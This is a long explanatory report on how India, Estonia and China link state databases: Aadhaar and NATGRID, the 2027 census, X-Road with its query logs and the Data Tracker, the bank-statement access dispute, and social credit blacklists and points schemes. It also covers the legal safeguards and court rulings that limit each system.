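The rules around the two checks explain more of the difference in outcomes than the technology does. In Andhra Pradesh, the card came with a new payment system. People were often paid in their own village, by someone other than the official who had been taking a cut, and those whose card didn't work still got paid. In Jharkhand, people collected rice from the same dealer as before but had to pass an extra identity check, and those who failed it often had no reliable alternative. The Aadhaar Act requires officials to accept other identification from people who have no number, but that right is hard to use against a dealer who controls the rice.

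Andhra Pradesh also had more administrative capacity than most states and spent a good deal of political capital on the cards, according to *Smartcards for smarter payments*, an article on the development economics site VoxDev. Other states may struggle to copy it. The designs were not randomly assigned to states, so the comparison between them is a judgement rather than an experimental result. In a later review of both trials, Muralidharan and colleagues put safeguards first among their five suggestions for governments.

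The trials also bear on the Indian government's main argument for Aadhaar, that it saves money. In 2025 the government publicised an estimate by the BlueKraft Digital Foundation that direct transfers had saved a cumulative 3.48 trillion rupees, largely by removing fake and duplicate recipients. Such totals usually can't separate fake cards from those of real families, since cancelling either reduces spending, so Telangana's cancelled cards would also have looked like savings.

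### The AI built on top

The government describes AI as the next layer. In February 2026 its shared platform, AIKosh, offered 7,541 datasets and 273 models from government and other sources, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). The platform is a small part of the national AI programme, whose five-year budget allocates about 2% to datasets and about 0.2% to work on safe and trusted AI. The budget is reproduced in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology.

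Much of the AI that citizens use is language software. Bhashini translates and handles speech in more than 36 languages, which helps people who can't read a form, and Kisan e-Mitra answers farmers' questions about government schemes. A mistake could send someone to the wrong office, but as described, these systems don't decide who gets a benefit.

Face-matching and fraud tools can do more damage. The committee praised Assam's Shiksha Setu, an app that records school attendance with AI, for identifying and removing 400,000 "ghost students" and saving money on meals, uniforms and textbooks. The committee did not say how many of them turned out to be real children, which matters given Haryana's experience with pensioners.

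There is no public evidence that Indians' personal files are used to train the shared language models. AIKosh's official description does not list identity, tax or welfare files among its contents, and the government's open data licence covers only non-sensitive public data. The Aadhaar Act also forbids using the stored fingerprints and iris scans for anything except issuing numbers and checking identity. Fraud models that learn to recognise false claims, however, must be trained on past claims, which are records about real people. Departments rarely publish which records they used.

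### From ration lists to police searches

India's most far-reaching search system, the National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID), developed outside the welfare state. The government conceived it after the November 2008 attacks on Mumbai, when investigators struggled to piece together the travels of David Headley, an American who had scouted targets for the attackers. NATGRID lets approved agencies query other bodies' databases, including those of airlines, banks, telephone companies and vehicle registries. Lok Sabha's *Functioning of NATGRID* (2012) records a member of parliament asking about privacy.

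In December 2025 The Hindu reported that the home ministry had linked NATGRID to the National Population Register, which lists about 1.19 billion residents by family. According to Vision IAS's *Govt. links intel grid to National Population Register* (2025), a digest of that report for civil service candidates, an officer investigating a suspect can now look up the suspect's relatives. NATGRID handles about 45,000 requests a month. It ranks them as non-sensitive, sensitive or highly sensitive, with bank statements in the top group, and logs every query.

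The family search is a lookup in a register, while Gandiva, the tool officers use for harder searches, also relies on statistical models. Like Telangana's system, it performs entity resolution. It can also compare a suspect's photograph with the pictures on phone subscriptions, driving licences and vehicle registrations, according to a blog post, Sahaas' *National Intelligence Grid or NATGRID* (2025). Scale matters here for the same reason as in the surname example. If a face-matching tool wrongly matched one stranger in a million, a search of a billion photographs would still return about a thousand strangers. An officer can narrow that list by age or district, but it should be a starting point for investigation, not grounds for arrest.

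Officials can make a reasonable case for the platform. A detective who once wrote to 20 offices and waited weeks can now get an answer quickly, and a central log may leave a better record than an informal call to a contact at a bank. The worry is function creep, because a tool for terrorism cases has become one for ordinary crime. Ten central agencies had access at first, but state police officers of superintendent rank and above now have it too, and the ministry has urged states to use it widely.

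Officials collected the data for the National Population Register in 2010, alongside preparations for the census, and updated it in 2015. In 2014, a minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the law obliged the government to create the register and that the government was considering combining it with Aadhaar. The Wire's *Will the CAA Rules Unravel a ‘Chronology’ That Lets Loose an NRC-NPR?* reports, based on information requests, that the home ministry linked the two databases in 2015. Many addresses in the register must now be wrong, and children born since the update are probably missing.

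### The 2027 census

India's next census will for the first time record people's Aadhaar, voter identity, passport and mobile numbers, according to The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect mobile, Aadhaar, bank accounts, ID details alongside caste* (2026). Enumerators record the document numbers only if people have them available. The census has 40 questions, up from 29 in 2011. Counting began in a few mountain areas in September 2026 and reaches most of the country in 2027.

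Several of the new census questions resemble those on the population register's 2019 trial form. Civilsdaily's *Ex-officials flag concerns over Census data quality, potential NPR, NRC link* (2026) summarises the objections of former census officials. They fear that people will give worse answers, and they see no statistical use for document numbers that other databases already hold. One of them, a former deputy registrar general, stressed that any link to the register remains speculative.

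The government points to Section 15 of the Census Act, which, according to the Press Information Bureau, bars anyone from using an individual's answers as evidence in court or sharing them with any institution. In late 2025 the government also said it had made no decision to update the National Population Register during the census, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Linking NATGRID with NPR*. But there is a precedent for worry, because in 1951 officials compiled a national register of citizens by copying out census slips, even though the confidentiality clause was already law.

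Not all opponents of the questionnaire oppose a register. K. Narayanan Unni argues in The India Forum's *Making Sense of the National Population Register* (2026) that India would benefit from one, as the United Nations recommends, but that officials should not collect it together with the census because the two need different data. Hindustan Times' editorial *Census as a registry of citizenship* (2026) sees administrative advantages in letting databases exchange data, but warns that the census will stop being an anonymous count. C. Chandramouli, who ran the 2011 census, cautions in Hindustan Times' *Gap in counting Indians left epistemic void* (2026) that a single identity authority could become an "overly powerful data-holder".

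### What the law allows

Two Supreme Court rulings limit the use of Aadhaar. In August 2017 nine judges held unanimously that the constitution protects privacy. A government may intrude on it only under a law, for a legitimate aim, and in proportion to that aim. In September 2018 five judges applied this test to Aadhaar and upheld it by four votes to one. The state may require the number for welfare benefits and tax returns, but the judges struck down rules that forced people to link it to bank accounts and phone numbers. They also curbed its use by private companies and told UIDAI to delete its logs of identity checks after six months. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, dissenting, would have struck down the whole act, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill, a procedure that denies the upper house a real vote.

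Parliament and the government have since loosened some of these limits. A 2019 amendment let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar when customers volunteer it, and rules from January 2025 let other private bodies apply to use it for purposes the government considers in the public interest.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 was supposed to supply the general law that the 2017 judges had wanted. It requires organisations to obtain consent or have another lawful ground, to keep data secure, and to erase it when they no longer need it. The state gets much easier terms:

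- The central government can exempt any state body from the act on grounds such as national security or public order.
- An office may reuse data that a person gave for one benefit to decide on another, without asking again. That is convenient for a widow who never applied for her pension, but it is also close to what the German census judges refused to allow.
- State bodies need not erase records when the purpose has ended.
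- Processing for research or statistics falls outside most of the act if it leads to no decision about a particular person, which may give departments room to train models on personal files.

The government argues that welfare offices could hardly function if they needed fresh consent for each use of personal data, and that police can't ask suspects for permission. Those are good reasons for narrow exemptions from the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. Critics object that the act lets ministers write the exemptions themselves, and that the government appoints the members of the Data Protection Board, which enforces the act.

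Most of the act is not yet in force. Under rules issued in November 2025, the main duties on data holders and people's rights to see and correct their records start in May 2027. One clause took effect immediately and amended the Right to Information Act so that officials can refuse any request for personal information without applying the exemption's former explicit public-interest test. Activists had used such requests to find out who was missing from ration and pension lists.

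Aadhaar holders can already check on UIDAI's website which organisations have verified their identity over the past six months. NATGRID offers nothing similar, and since 2011 it has been exempt from the Right to Information Act except for allegations of corruption or human rights abuse. Sunita can therefore find out that a ration dealer checked her fingerprint, but not whether a police officer looked up her family.

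## Estonia's X-Road: separate databases and logged queries

An Estonian in Sunita's position could find out more by logging in to the state portal, eesti.ee, where residents can see which offices have looked up their records in 22 government databases. Since 2001 Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people, has connected its offices' databases through X-Road, a data exchange system that applies the same security rules to every query.

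Every office uses the same 11-digit personal code, the kind of uniform identifier that worried the German judges. Estonia protects residents by requiring offices to have permission for each lookup and by keeping a record of it.

### One query, step by step

Kadri Tamm, an invented example, has a newborn daughter. A caseworker at the Social Insurance Board, which pays family benefits, needs to confirm who the child's parents are. That information is in the population register, which the interior ministry runs.

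Both bodies must already be members of X-Road. The Information System Authority, the state agency that operates it, verifies each organisation before adding it to a directory. Each member runs a security server, a gateway between its own software and the internet, and obtains digital certificates that identify the server and let the organisation sign messages. Finally, the owner of the population register must have given the Board permission to use this particular service, and that permission covers only looking up a child's parents.

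The query then runs as follows:

1. The caseworker enters the child's personal code. The Board's software passes the request to the Board's security server, normally with the caseworker's own code and a case number.
2. The security server finds the population register's server in its copy of the directory. It signs the request with the Board's key, so the Board can't later deny sending it or claim that it sent something else.
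3. The two security servers check each other's certificates and open an encrypted connection. The request travels directly between them, without passing through a central computer.
4. The register's server verifies the signature and checks the list of permissions. If the Board has no right to this service, the query ends there.
5. The register returns the answer. Its security server signs the reply and sends it back by the same route.
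6. Each server saves the messages in its own log. An outside timestamping service stamps a digital fingerprint of the log entries, so anyone who later alters or backdates one leaves evidence of having done so.

X-Road keeps no central copy of the records. The authority's central server distributes the directory, while the personal data stay with the two parties exchanging them. A hacker who breaks into one office gets only that office's files.

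However, the signature identifies the Board, not the caseworker. X-Road leaves each member to check who its staff are and why they want the information. The request would look the same if the caseworker were a neighbour looking Kadri up out of curiosity. Separate storage doesn't prevent profiling either, since an office with permission to query ten databases could compile a detailed file on Kadri within seconds.

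Estonian law forbids public bodies from setting up separate databases that collect the same data. The once-only principle is based on this rule. The state should ask people for a fact once, and any office that needs it later should query the office that holds it. Kadri doesn't have to send her daughter's birth certificate to the Board, the health insurer and the city's kindergartens. But a wrong entry in the population register reaches every office that relies on it, as the false deaths in Haryana did, though officials have only one entry to correct.

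### Seeing who looked

The Data Tracker shows residents these lookups in one place. To join it, a database's owner must build an X-Road service that reports each use of personal data in a standard format, according to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*. An office's internal auditors can use a related tool to monitor staff searches.

The tracker has been on the portal since 2017 but covers few databases because offices join voluntarily. Ott Velsberg, until recently the government's chief data officer, told Plantera in *What it takes to get AI working in government* that most offices opposed the tracker when he started in 2018. He expected more than 60 information systems to adopt it during 2026. Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, says the tracker has helped to uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack.

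In November 2026 the government approved a bill that would extend the data tracker to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). Parliament still has to pass it. People under surveillance would get a notice only after the proceedings ended.

Residents can also send their government records to companies through a consent service, much as India's Account Aggregator passes on bank data. Velsberg began work on it at the end of 2018, but the government set its legal basis only in March 2026. A mortgage applicant can authorise a bank to fetch records the state already holds, and the bank can then process the application in minutes. A patient can let a private company analyse their health data without letting it keep a copy. Velsberg says this puts people in control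 of what the government knows about them. That control may be weaker in practice, because a borrower who refuses consent could face a slower application or be unable to apply.

### The AI built on the registers

Officials count more than 220 uses of AI in Estonia's public sector. By the government's own estimate, these are worth close to €60 million a year, or about €270,000 per use. Many of the most discussed tools help civil servants with paperwork and seldom need anyone's personal file. Officials in just two ministries spent over 33,000 hours a year, worth about €700,000, on briefing notes. Other software drafts procurement documents from a short description or checks bills for contradictions with EU law. Velsberg said the government planned to save work worth roughly €97 million over two years.

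The unemployment fund's prediction tool, OTT, does need personal files. This statistical model estimates how likely a jobseeker is to find work and to lose it again, and it shows the counsellor ten factors behind the estimate. Researchers at the University of Tartu and the company Nortal built it in 2019 from five years of records on unemployed people, drawn from the fund and other databases. The Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who checks whether laws and public bodies respect the constitution, sent advisers to watch counsellors use it in 2024. She found no breach of jobseekers' rights and no unlawful use of their data, according to the Office of the Chancellor of Justice's *2024/2025 Overview of the Chancellor of Justice of Estonia Activities* (2026). A counsellor always makes the final decision. She recommended that the fund tell people more about the tool on its website.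 Her review covered legality, so it doesn't show whether OTT's predictions are accurate or help anyone find a job sooner.

Family benefits use simpler technology, a database lookup followed by written rules. Since 2019, parents have not had to apply first. The Social Insurance Board's software finds new births in the population register, works out what each family can claim, and sends the parents an offer to confirm online. The same joined records can therefore reach people who would never have filled in a form. The OECD rates Estonia at 0.92 out of 1 for such proactive services, against an average of 0.67.

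Ülle Madise, Chancellor of Justice until October 2026, objected that Estonian society had never agreed that the state should analyse people's lives and then "rush to 'help' them" in the name of proactive services. Her objection applies more strongly to services based on predictions than to a child benefit, which most parents expect and which depends on one recorded fact.

Bürokratt, the government's virtual assistant, is the Estonian AI project best known abroad, but its present role is modest. According to the Information System Authority's *Artificial Intelligence*, it answers questions about public services in everyday Estonian and hands over to a human when it cannot answer. It began as software that classified a question and returned a prepared answer, which is simpler than generating one with a language model. The early ambition was a single assistant through which people could use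 any public service. The agency now runs a separate project, Aruait, to work out the rules and technology that offices would need to use autonomous AI assistants safely.

### Bank statements and the enforcement register

Bailiffs and state agencies use the enforcement register to order banks to freeze accounts and to request information that banks hold. The register replaced an older system on 1 January 2024. Every agency with access to the old system automatically received access to the new one, according to Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*.

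Over the next 14 months, agencies sent banks tens of thousands of requests. When Madise investigated, she found that several agencies had obtained full bank statements under laws too vague to allow it. The register had no statute, the founding regulation that a database must have before it starts work. Supervision was a formality, and there were no outside checks. According to Via Baltica's news digest *Estonia*, the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates suspected money laundering, had viewed about 2,000 statements although the law gave it only basic facts about accounts.

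Madise compared reading someone's bank statement with surveillance because it can reveal their habits, beliefs, whereabouts and friends. She pointed out in ERR News' *Justice chancellor* that investigators need permission from a court or, in some cases, a prosecutor even to find out whom a suspect telephoned. The unit had not needed anyone's permission to get the bank statements.

These requests probably ran over X-Road. Via Baltica reported that the unit used "the data exchange layer connected to the enforcement register", and "data exchange layer" is the usual Estonian term for X-Road. Madise's overview refers only to an "information exchange environment". Whether the requests used X-Road has limited importance, because X-Road checks that a member has permission to use a service. The agencies had permission to use the register, but they lacked a clear legal right to the data they received.

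The register kept little that could have exposed this. It passed on the banks' answers without storing them, Logussov explains in *Täitemenetluse seadustiku ning tsiviilkohtumenetluse seadustiku ja täitemenetluse seadustiku rakendamise seaduse muutmise seadus*, the justice ministry's memorandum to a later bill. Under the statute that the minister finally adopted in July 2025, the register keeps data on each request for 30 days. An agency must give the bank its purpose, a case reference and a legal basis, and save these in its own system. Neither the ministry nor the centre that runs the register can see these details, so an inspector judging a request must go to the office that made it or to the bank.

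No one told the account holders because no rule specified who should. European data protection law lets people ask an office how it uses their data, but account holders would have had to suspect something first and then write to each agency separately. The register could not show them the requests because it lacked the information needed to do so, and the agencies had no duty to join the Data Tracker. In some cases the unit also has a good reason not to tell account holders, since a suspect who learns of an inquiry can move the money.

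### The unit's reply and the bank's claim

The unit told ERR, the public broadcaster, that it had suspended such requests, and Pakosta then suspended its access to the register. The unit's head, Matis Mäeker, spent the following year arguing for access to be restored. In Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026), he described a fraud in which the stolen money left the country one day and was spread across 14 banks by the next. He said that if Finnish police asked where such money had gone in Estonia, the unit might have to apologise and say it could not tell them. Foreign partners who get slow answers also respond slowly to Estonia's requests. His argument shows why an investigator might need statements quickly, but not why parliament couldn't have set the conditions first.

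LHV, an Estonian bank, pursued the matter as a breach of its contract. In July 2025 it notified the unit that it intended to claim a penalty of €247.5 million, about €192,000 for each of the 1,289 times it believed the unit had unlawfully obtained its clients' statements since 2020. The clients could not have known that the unit was obtaining their statements. Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages of €247 million from FIU over banking data access* reproduces part of the letter.

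LHV also stopped giving the unit any statements, and this dispute reached court before the one over money. In spring 2026 the Tallinn Administrative Court ruled that the bank had the right to refuse, and the unit appealed.

In late October 2026 parliament restored the access under tighter rules, described in Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). The unit may request a statement only for a specific case, only as far as necessary, and only when it can't get the information another way. It must log each request and document the reasons, and the Data Protection Inspectorate will review them regularly. The tax board also regained automatic access but must now explain why it didn't get the data from the taxpayer, according to Äripäev's *Maksuamet sai tagasi otsetee pangasaladusele* (2026).

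Finance minister Jürgen Ligi called the long interruption a disproportionate response to Madise's concerns. By then Madise had become president, so at the end of October it was up to her whether to sign the law or return it to parliament.

### The superdatabase law

On 19 June 2025, about two weeks before Madise's findings on bank statements became public, parliament passed a law that would have let the same unit combine data from several state registers and search everyone in them for possible signs of money laundering. Newspapers called it the "superdatabase" law. It allowed profiling and text and data mining on records from which officials had removed people's identities but could restore them, according to ERR News' *Money laundering 'superdatabase' amendment fails to gain a single Riigikogu vote*. Such methods usually use statistical models to find patterns, whereas an ordinary X-Road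 query looks up one person for one purpose.

The finance ministry had practical reasons for wanting the system. In the memorandum to the bill, *Rahapesu ja terrorismi rahastamise tõkestamise seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, Malm and Mägi explain that the unit's staff still analysed broad risks by hand, too slowly to give a current picture. International standards encourage such units to use analytical software, and European assessors had found gaps in Estonia's law. The ministry meant to pay for the system from the EU's recovery fund, which came with a deadline, so it skipped the usual concept paper.

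Lawyers and businesses objected to the haste. The Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Amendments to the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act Are in Conflict* describes complaints by the Chamber and the Bar Association that the ministry had not properly assessed the risks to personal data, had ignored the EU's AI law, and had not considered whether a less intrusive method would work. The two bodies also asked how anyone could challenge an automated decision.

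President Alar Karis refused to sign the law on 3 July 2025. In his decision, Vabariigi President's *Rahapesu ja terrorismi rahastamise tõkestamise seaduse ning rahvusvahelise sanktsiooni seaduse muutmise seaduse* (2025), he objected to a clause that let the unit withhold information from people whenever disclosure would hinder its work, though not to data mining as such. Mäeker had told a parliamentary committee that secrecy mattered because a money launderer who asked the unit and learned that it had no file on him would know that nobody had caught him. Karis replied that another clause already allowed refusals to prevent crime, so the broader one would merely let the unit decide for itself when to stay silent. He relied on the right to informational self-determination, which Estonia's Supreme Court, like the German court before it, had derived from the constitution.

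The ministry had suggested that people instead ask each original register what it held on them. Karis answered that this would not tell them why, or how far, the unit had combined and analysed their data. X-Road's logs have a similar limit, because once an office has copied a register into its own system, the register's log shows the transfer but not the thousands of searches the office may run on its copy.

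When the law returned to parliament unchanged, nobody voted for it, 70 members voted against, 17 abstained and 14 were absent. The question was whether to pass the same text again. Rejecting it reopened the bill for amendments, so members who wanted a revised version also had good reason to vote against it. The powers that Daily Baltic lists in the October 2026 law concern particular cases and on-site inspections, and do not include profiling the population.

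### Who reads the logs

In the bank statement affair, the computers could not detect the problem because each request came from an agency with working access. The law lacked a clause authorizing the requests, which Madise's office discovered by asking officials for information and reading the statute. A signed log would have helped her prove which agency sent each request, but lawful and unlawful requests could have produced identical entries.

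Logs also deter misuse only if somebody outside the office sees them, and Estonia has begun to enforce this. Agencies that use the enforcement register had to connect to the Data Tracker by 1 October 2026. The tax board and the bailiffs did, but the police and the Internal Security Service did not finish their software in time. Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026) reports that the ministry asked on 22 October for their access to be shut off. Detectives then lost a quick way to get bank data in criminal cases until the software was ready.

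Residents can't do this checking alone, because they learn of the most sensitive searches late or never. The duty to connect doesn't apply to the security service's intelligence work, and any agency may delay or withhold an entry where the law allows it. An inspector has to read the files for those searches. When Madise's advisers examined surveillance files at police stations, they found that officers at two stations had put the wrong person under surveillance, a mistake the person affected may have no reason to suspect.

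AI agents will probably make many more queries than people do, and it will matter who or what made each one. In November 2026 the government approved a plan to give agents their own identity codes, so that an office could tell whether a person or software acting for them took an action, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). Critics called the plan a publicity stunt. The distinction is useful at least for logs, because an entry under a person's code would otherwise not show whether the person or their AI assistant had made the query.

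The National Audit Office has started auditing the Financial Intelligence Unit's queries to state databases. It will check whether staff have the right access, whether anyone supervises the queries effectively, and whether an outsider can check them afterwards. The audit report is due in the third quarter of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *National Audit Office begins audit of FIU data requests* (2026).

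## China's social credit pilots and the pooling of government records

Chinese authorities have spent two decades trying to copy records from separate offices onto shared platforms, so that a company or person who breaks one office's rules loses privileges at others. Estonia, by contrast, leaves records in separate offices. The Chinese effort, called the social credit system, grew out of attempts in the 1990s to build credit histories for rural borrowers and small firms. Officials later extended it to problems such as fake goods, unsafe food and unpaid court judgments. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the system with a target date of 2020.

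China has no national social credit score for individuals, although foreign politicians often describe a system in which an algorithm scores every citizen. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, found a loose set of programmes, involving 47 institutions, that mostly enforce existing laws.

### Four systems under one name

| System | Who runs it | Whom it covers | What happens with the records |
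|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reports | The People's Bank of China, the central bank | Borrowers | Lenders look up past loans and repayments |
| Compliance files | Market regulators and other agencies | Companies and other organisations | Regulators look up permits and penalties, and rate firms |
| Blacklists | Courts and agencies | People and companies with serious violations | Several agencies impose penalties together |
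| Points schemes | Some city governments | Residents | High scorers get small rewards |

The central bank's credit reports work much like those in other countries. The bank said it would remove overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan from the reports of people who repaid them by March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China to clear small overdue personal debts from credit records* (2025).

Most social credit work concerns companies. At least 44 state agencies were supplying records for company files by 2020, according to a report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Points schemes get the most attention abroad, but only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities have one, according to SCCEI's *Assessing China's “National Model” Social Credit System*, a Stanford University summary of research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas.

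A private product, Sesame Credit, added to the confusion. An affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba launched it in 2015, using a statistical model of people's shopping habits to give each person a three-digit score. Friends' scores made up five per cent of that score, according to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*. The central bank refused Sesame Credit a licence in 2017, but it survives as a voluntary scheme.

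Scholars disagree about whether the government ever wanted a score for everyone. Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hobbling Big Brother*, read the 2014 plan as calling for one. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, argues that the main blueprints never mentioned mass scoring and that the State Council first proposed to "explore" personal scores in late 2016. Cities built their own scoring systems. Rongcheng, in eastern China, started residents at 1,000 points. Another model city, which Tsai and colleagues call City Z, started them at 550 and capped scores at 1,000. Cities use different criteria and generally don't share the results, so a national ranking would require scoring people again.

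### Rongcheng's thousand points

Rongcheng, on the coast of Shandong province, ran the best-known points scheme. Its social credit office had eight staff for 740,000 adults, according to a Foreign Policy article in the records of the US House of Representatives (2018). Residents lost five points for a traffic ticket.

The South China Morning Post's 2019 report *The complex reality of China's social credit system* counted more than 200 ways to gain or lose points. Residents gained points by volunteering, giving blood or reporting counterfeit goods, and lost them by evading tax or breaking contracts or family planning rules. Each resident's total determined their grade, from AAA to D. People at the top got free medical check-ups, 30 cubic metres of free water a year and 300 yuan off their heating bill. People with a D lost access to government subsidies and jobs and had trouble borrowing.

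In the village of Jiakuang Majia, Yang Qiuyun and nine other "information gatherers" recorded good deeds with pen and paper. A man who spent eight hours putting up a basketball hoop got two points, and one who donated a television worth 3,000 yuan got 30. Yang added up the scores each month on a calculator, and the village committee gave high scorers rice, cooking oil and cash. She said the work left her no time to farm. Nobody in her part of the village lost a point in the scheme's first year.

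The scheme relied on written rules and arithmetic, and villagers did the monitoring. Few people in the city centre had heard of it. Public employees followed it more closely because hospitals and other public institutions required an A rating for permanent jobs.

Most residents could ignore Rongcheng's scheme, but officials could use it to punish people who persistently complained to higher authorities. Petitioning is a legal last resort for Chinese citizens whose local officials have failed them, and it embarrasses those officials. In 2018 Rongcheng began deducting 10 points for each repeated online petition made "in spite". A man surnamed Gao sent more than 1,000 letters about his mother's old medical dispute. Officials deducted 950 points for 95 of them, which put him in grade D.

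Liu and Rona-Tas found the same pattern in a north-eastern city of a million people that they call Meritown. Its 2019 rulebook had 389 items, 265 of them penalties. About two-thirds of the offences were already against the law. Political offences were the largest group among the 71 that automatically lowered someone's grade, and two-thirds of these political offences involved petitioning. Under the rules, 300 hours of volunteering could cancel out the penalty for abusing a family member. Rural residents were eligible for far fewer rewards than city dwellers, and government staff faced extra rules, including one against playing cards at work. Residents could appeal their scores online.

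### How the centre reined in the cities

Chinese journalists had attacked such schemes years before most foreigners heard of them. In 2010 Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, put residents' names, addresses and scores on the front page of a local newspaper. Residents lost points for offences that included running a red light and having a second child. *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025) describes how the investigative newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily published a scathing report, after which other critics compared the scores to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese occupiers had issued in the 1930s and 1940s. County officials dropped some of the deductions but wouldn't tell reporters which.

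In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, the central government's economic planning body, said cities could use scores only to reward people. In 2020 several cities blacklisted people for not wearing masks, and Anqing blacklisted a resident for posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. That November the State Council told officials to record only conduct that laws or formal regulations cover, and to base each record on a legally binding document. It also forbade them to make banks or news media punish anyone, according to the translation in Pekingnology's *Beijing reins in the social credit system to prevent official abuse* (2020).

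Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and reward-only in 2021. The China Story reports that when German journalists visited in 2024, they found that nobody cared about collecting points any more. Schemes in other cities had never attracted many users. According to MERICS, about 5% of residents in Xiamen and 15% in Hangzhou had activated their accounts, and fewer used them regularly. The NDRC's 2024 action plan still included work on points as an incentive.

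Criticism from lawyers, newspapers and even state media helped bring about these limits. But the limits rest on central guidance, which the government can change more easily than a statute. The NDRC published a draft social credit law in late 2022. It had not passed by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's bill-tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law*. A May 2026 report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026*, did not include it among the bills it highlighted from the legislature's agenda. The China Story attributes the delay to ministries failing to agree on what "credit" means.

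### From a court judgment to a travel ban

The blacklists have more force than the points did. The largest is the Supreme People's Court's list of about nine million people who have defied a judgment. In the 28 model cities that MERICS examined, 70% to 90% of blacklistings were for defying a judgment.

In an invented example, Zhou Min, who runs a small printing shop, loses a lawsuit over 80,000 yuan she owes a supplier. She doesn't pay, so the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment. Some courts phone debtors after the judgment but before enforcement. One in Inner Mongolia does this, and its debt restructuring centre has settled more than 2,500 cases since 2024, according to the Supreme People's Court's website.

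The court then orders Zhou to pay and to declare her property. Judges may list her only if she can pay and refuses, or if she obstructs them, for instance by hiding assets. They should not list someone who can't pay. The Supreme People's Court stressed this distinction when it published model cases in July 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement*. A debtor who can't pay may still get a separate order that restricts her spending. The Supreme People's Court's rules on high spending date from 2010.

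Once Zhou is on the list, her name and part of her identity number appear online. When she tries to buy a plane or high-speed rail ticket, the seller looks up her identity number in a database and refuses the sale. No model estimates how trustworthy she is. She also can't stay in luxury hotels or send her children to expensive private schools. By the end of 2018, the list had blocked the purchase of 17 million air tickets and 5.4 million high-speed rail tickets, according to the South China Morning Post.

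If Zhou pays, the court must remove her from the list within three working days, under rules the Supreme People's Court revised in 2017. Otherwise a listing normally lasts two years, and judges can add one to three years for violence or repeated evasion.

If the listing is a mistake, she writes to the court that listed her. That court has 15 days to review her objection and, if she is right, three working days to correct the entry. If it refuses, she has ten days to apply to the next court up, which also has 15 days to decide. She stays on the list while she waits. Her options are better than Dhuli Chand's were when Haryana's database recorded him as dead, because the deadlines are fixed and a different court hears the second complaint. But both courts belong to the same system that runs the list and uses it to get debts collected.

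The list shrank for the first time in 2024, when courts added 2.457 million entries, 23% fewer than the year before, and removed 2.821 million through what they call credit repair, according to court figures reposted on Webull, a share-trading platform. China Daily reported in January 2026 that it had shrunk again in 2025. The court sees this as proof that enforcement works. Most of those removed had presumably paid or settled, so the removals are weak evidence of how many listings were wrong.

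Penalties are often out of proportion to the debt. Courts have blacklisted companies over fines of 500 yuan and barred their executives from flying. Some agencies have also threatened to blacklist people for conduct unrelated to money. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school over compulsory teaching in Mandarin, according to MERICS.

Blacklists are still spreading. New rules for a list of serious offenders in finance came out in July 2026, according to the state news site China.com.cn. Removal from a blacklist does not always erase the record. A commentary in the state-run *Economic Daily* that October said credit repair should never delete the history, only change a record's status from "unrepaired" to "repaired".

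### What people approved of, and what they knew

Surveys find strong support for social credit in China. Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 internet users in early 2018. About 80% approved and 1% disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated and urban respondents were the most supportive. People under an authoritarian government may hide their objections, and online samples leave out many poor and rural people, who fared worst under Meritown's rules.

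It is also unclear what respondents were approving of. More than 80% of them had used a commercial scheme like Sesame Credit, while 7% said they belonged to a government one. Tsai and colleagues studied City Z, which had been scoring its 6.91 million registered adults since 2018. They interviewed only 11 ordinary residents, most of whom didn't know about the scheme, but officials confirmed that it was kept secret. One told them that "dividing the people into different levels will definitely cause protests". The city had given out no rewards or penalties, and 99% of its adults scored above the starting mark.

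Kostka, Xu Xu and Xun Cao later tested how information about the system affects support for it, in an experiment on 750 university students in three regions. Students who read about its potential for repression supported it less than those who didn't. Reading about its role in keeping order did not raise support, perhaps because students had already heard that argument. In a separate survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned of social credit from state media were more supportive, though they may already have trusted the government more. Support probably also depends on who people think will be blacklisted. MERICS cites a China Youth Daily poll in which 84% of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it.

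### 80.7 billion records

The government kept pooling company records as the city scores faded. By April 2025 the national credit information platform held 80.7 billion records on 180 million businesses, or about 450 each, according to Xinhua's *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development* (2025). The records range from registrations to tax payments. The main benefit officials advertise is credit for small firms. Banks had issued 37.3 trillion yuan in loans through a linked platform, 9.4 trillion of it without collateral. A small firm with no property to pledge may well gain from letting a bank see that it pays its taxes, but the loan total includes loans that banks would have made anyway.

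The number of records is a poor guide to what officials know. There were already 50 billion records around 2020, but MERICS found that even model cities held only one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. Much of the other data was irrelevant or of low quality.

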